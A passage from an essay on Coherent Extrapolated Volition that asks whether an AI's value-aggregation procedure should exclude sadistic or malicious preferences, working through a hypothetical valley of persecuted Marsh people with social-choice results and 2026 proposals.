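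The rule doesn't cover victims whom somebody creates after the extrapolation. A sadist with his own computers could still want to make minds and hurt them. The designer could extend the rule to any mind that might exist, but then somebody would have to work out what minds that don't yet exist would approve of.

### What happens if only the person affected decides

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026), an economics paper, examines a stricter form of the idea. It divides each person's preferences into one part about their own life and another about other people's lives. *Individual sovereignty* means that when a choice affects only one person, society follows that person's preference. Mori proves that, under standard assumptions about risk, society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of what people want for themselves. What they want for others can affect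 only the weights.

In the valley, the sum would leave out both the haters' wish to hurt the Marsh people and the wish of the Marsh people's friends to protect them. Cederborg's rule is better in this respect because it keeps wishes that express concern.

Contempt could also affect the outcome through the weights people give each other. In one method that Mori analyses, society's relative weight on any two people is the geometric mean of the relative weights everyone gives them. Suppose each of the 80 Hill and River people cares ten times as much about a Hill person as about a Marsh person, and each of the 20 Marsh people has the opposite bias. Society would then give a Hill person 10^0.8 × 10^−0.2, or about four times the weight of a Marsh person, even if nobody wanted a Marsh person hurt. The method assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, so it wouldn't apply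 to outright haters.

Rules of this kind can also go against what everyone wants. Suppose there are only the 80 Hill and River people, and each wants to hurt the other group with a strength of 9 and to avoid being hurt with a strength of 8. All 80 would then prefer a future in which both groups suffer to one in which neither does. Mori's rule would still choose the future in which neither suffers, violating the *Pareto principle*, which says that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

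Chang would keep the Pareto principle by letting people give up their protection when they all want to. Cederborg's second condition allows this too, because the Hill and River people could approve of each other's wishes. A designer who objected to this would need a rule that protects people even from harm they accept, which would be even less neutral.

### Proposals from 2026

*Position* bases its fixed floor on an idealised human standard, which is what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to meet. The AI tries to solve people's problems competently, but it may not sacrifice accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to do so, and it can refuse when no acceptable answer exists. *Position* also argues against relying on procedure alone, because people with bad values may endorse those values when they negotiate.

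These limits would stop the AI from inventing a story about poisoned wells, but they don't test for malice. If the valley's laws openly ordered the Marsh people to leave and officials applied them predictably, an AI could help carry out the order without lying. *Position* treats unjust laws as a separate problem and keeps other safeguards against harmful but lawful requests. The floor mainly excludes dishonest or corrupt means, so stopping a hateful goal would depend on those other safeguards.

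Developers already write moral rules for existing systems. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask the models to act on good values and avoid harmful actions. But a mistake in such a document is easier to correct than one in the goal of an AI that decides humanity's future, so the practice doesn't settle whether CEV should have a similar rule.

The extrapolated people could also write the exclusion themselves. *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (Segal and Zhou, 2026) studies people who won't combine their preferences with ones they consider wrong, for instance because those preferences harm others. Such people may still compromise with someone who agrees that the preferences are wrong but thinks society should accept them. The paper proposes two methods for combining preferences at two levels in such cases. The designer would then not have to judge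 which wishes are wrong, but the 80 haters might decide that the Marsh people's wishes are.

### Whether the clauses were neutral to begin with

Adding an exclusion sacrifices less neutrality if the original procedure wasn't very neutral to begin with. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem value-laden. Yudkowsky included people's influence on one another partly because it makes them nicer, and he accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. So a designer who rejects a rule against sadism because it is a moral judgement has already made several other moral judgements in defining the procedure.

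Some clauses are more controversial than others. Al-Qaeda programmers would welcome a clause about knowing more, because they expect knowledge to prove them right, and almost anyone would advise an enemy to include it. Most people would probably also advise an enemy not to count the wishes of those who enjoy cruelty for its own sake, so a narrow rule against sadism may be nearly as neutral as the knowledge clause. A rule against the punisher is much less neutral, because many sincere believers would see it as a rule against their religion.

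The initial dynamic can rewrite itself, so most of the designer's other choices would be easier to correct than an exclusion. If malicious wishes also don't count in the vote on whether to keep the rule, a wish the designer has wrongly classed as malicious can't count toward changing it. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this kind of one-way step. The designer could instead let the rule lapse after the first round, but the 80 haters could then vote to hurt the Marsh people in the second.
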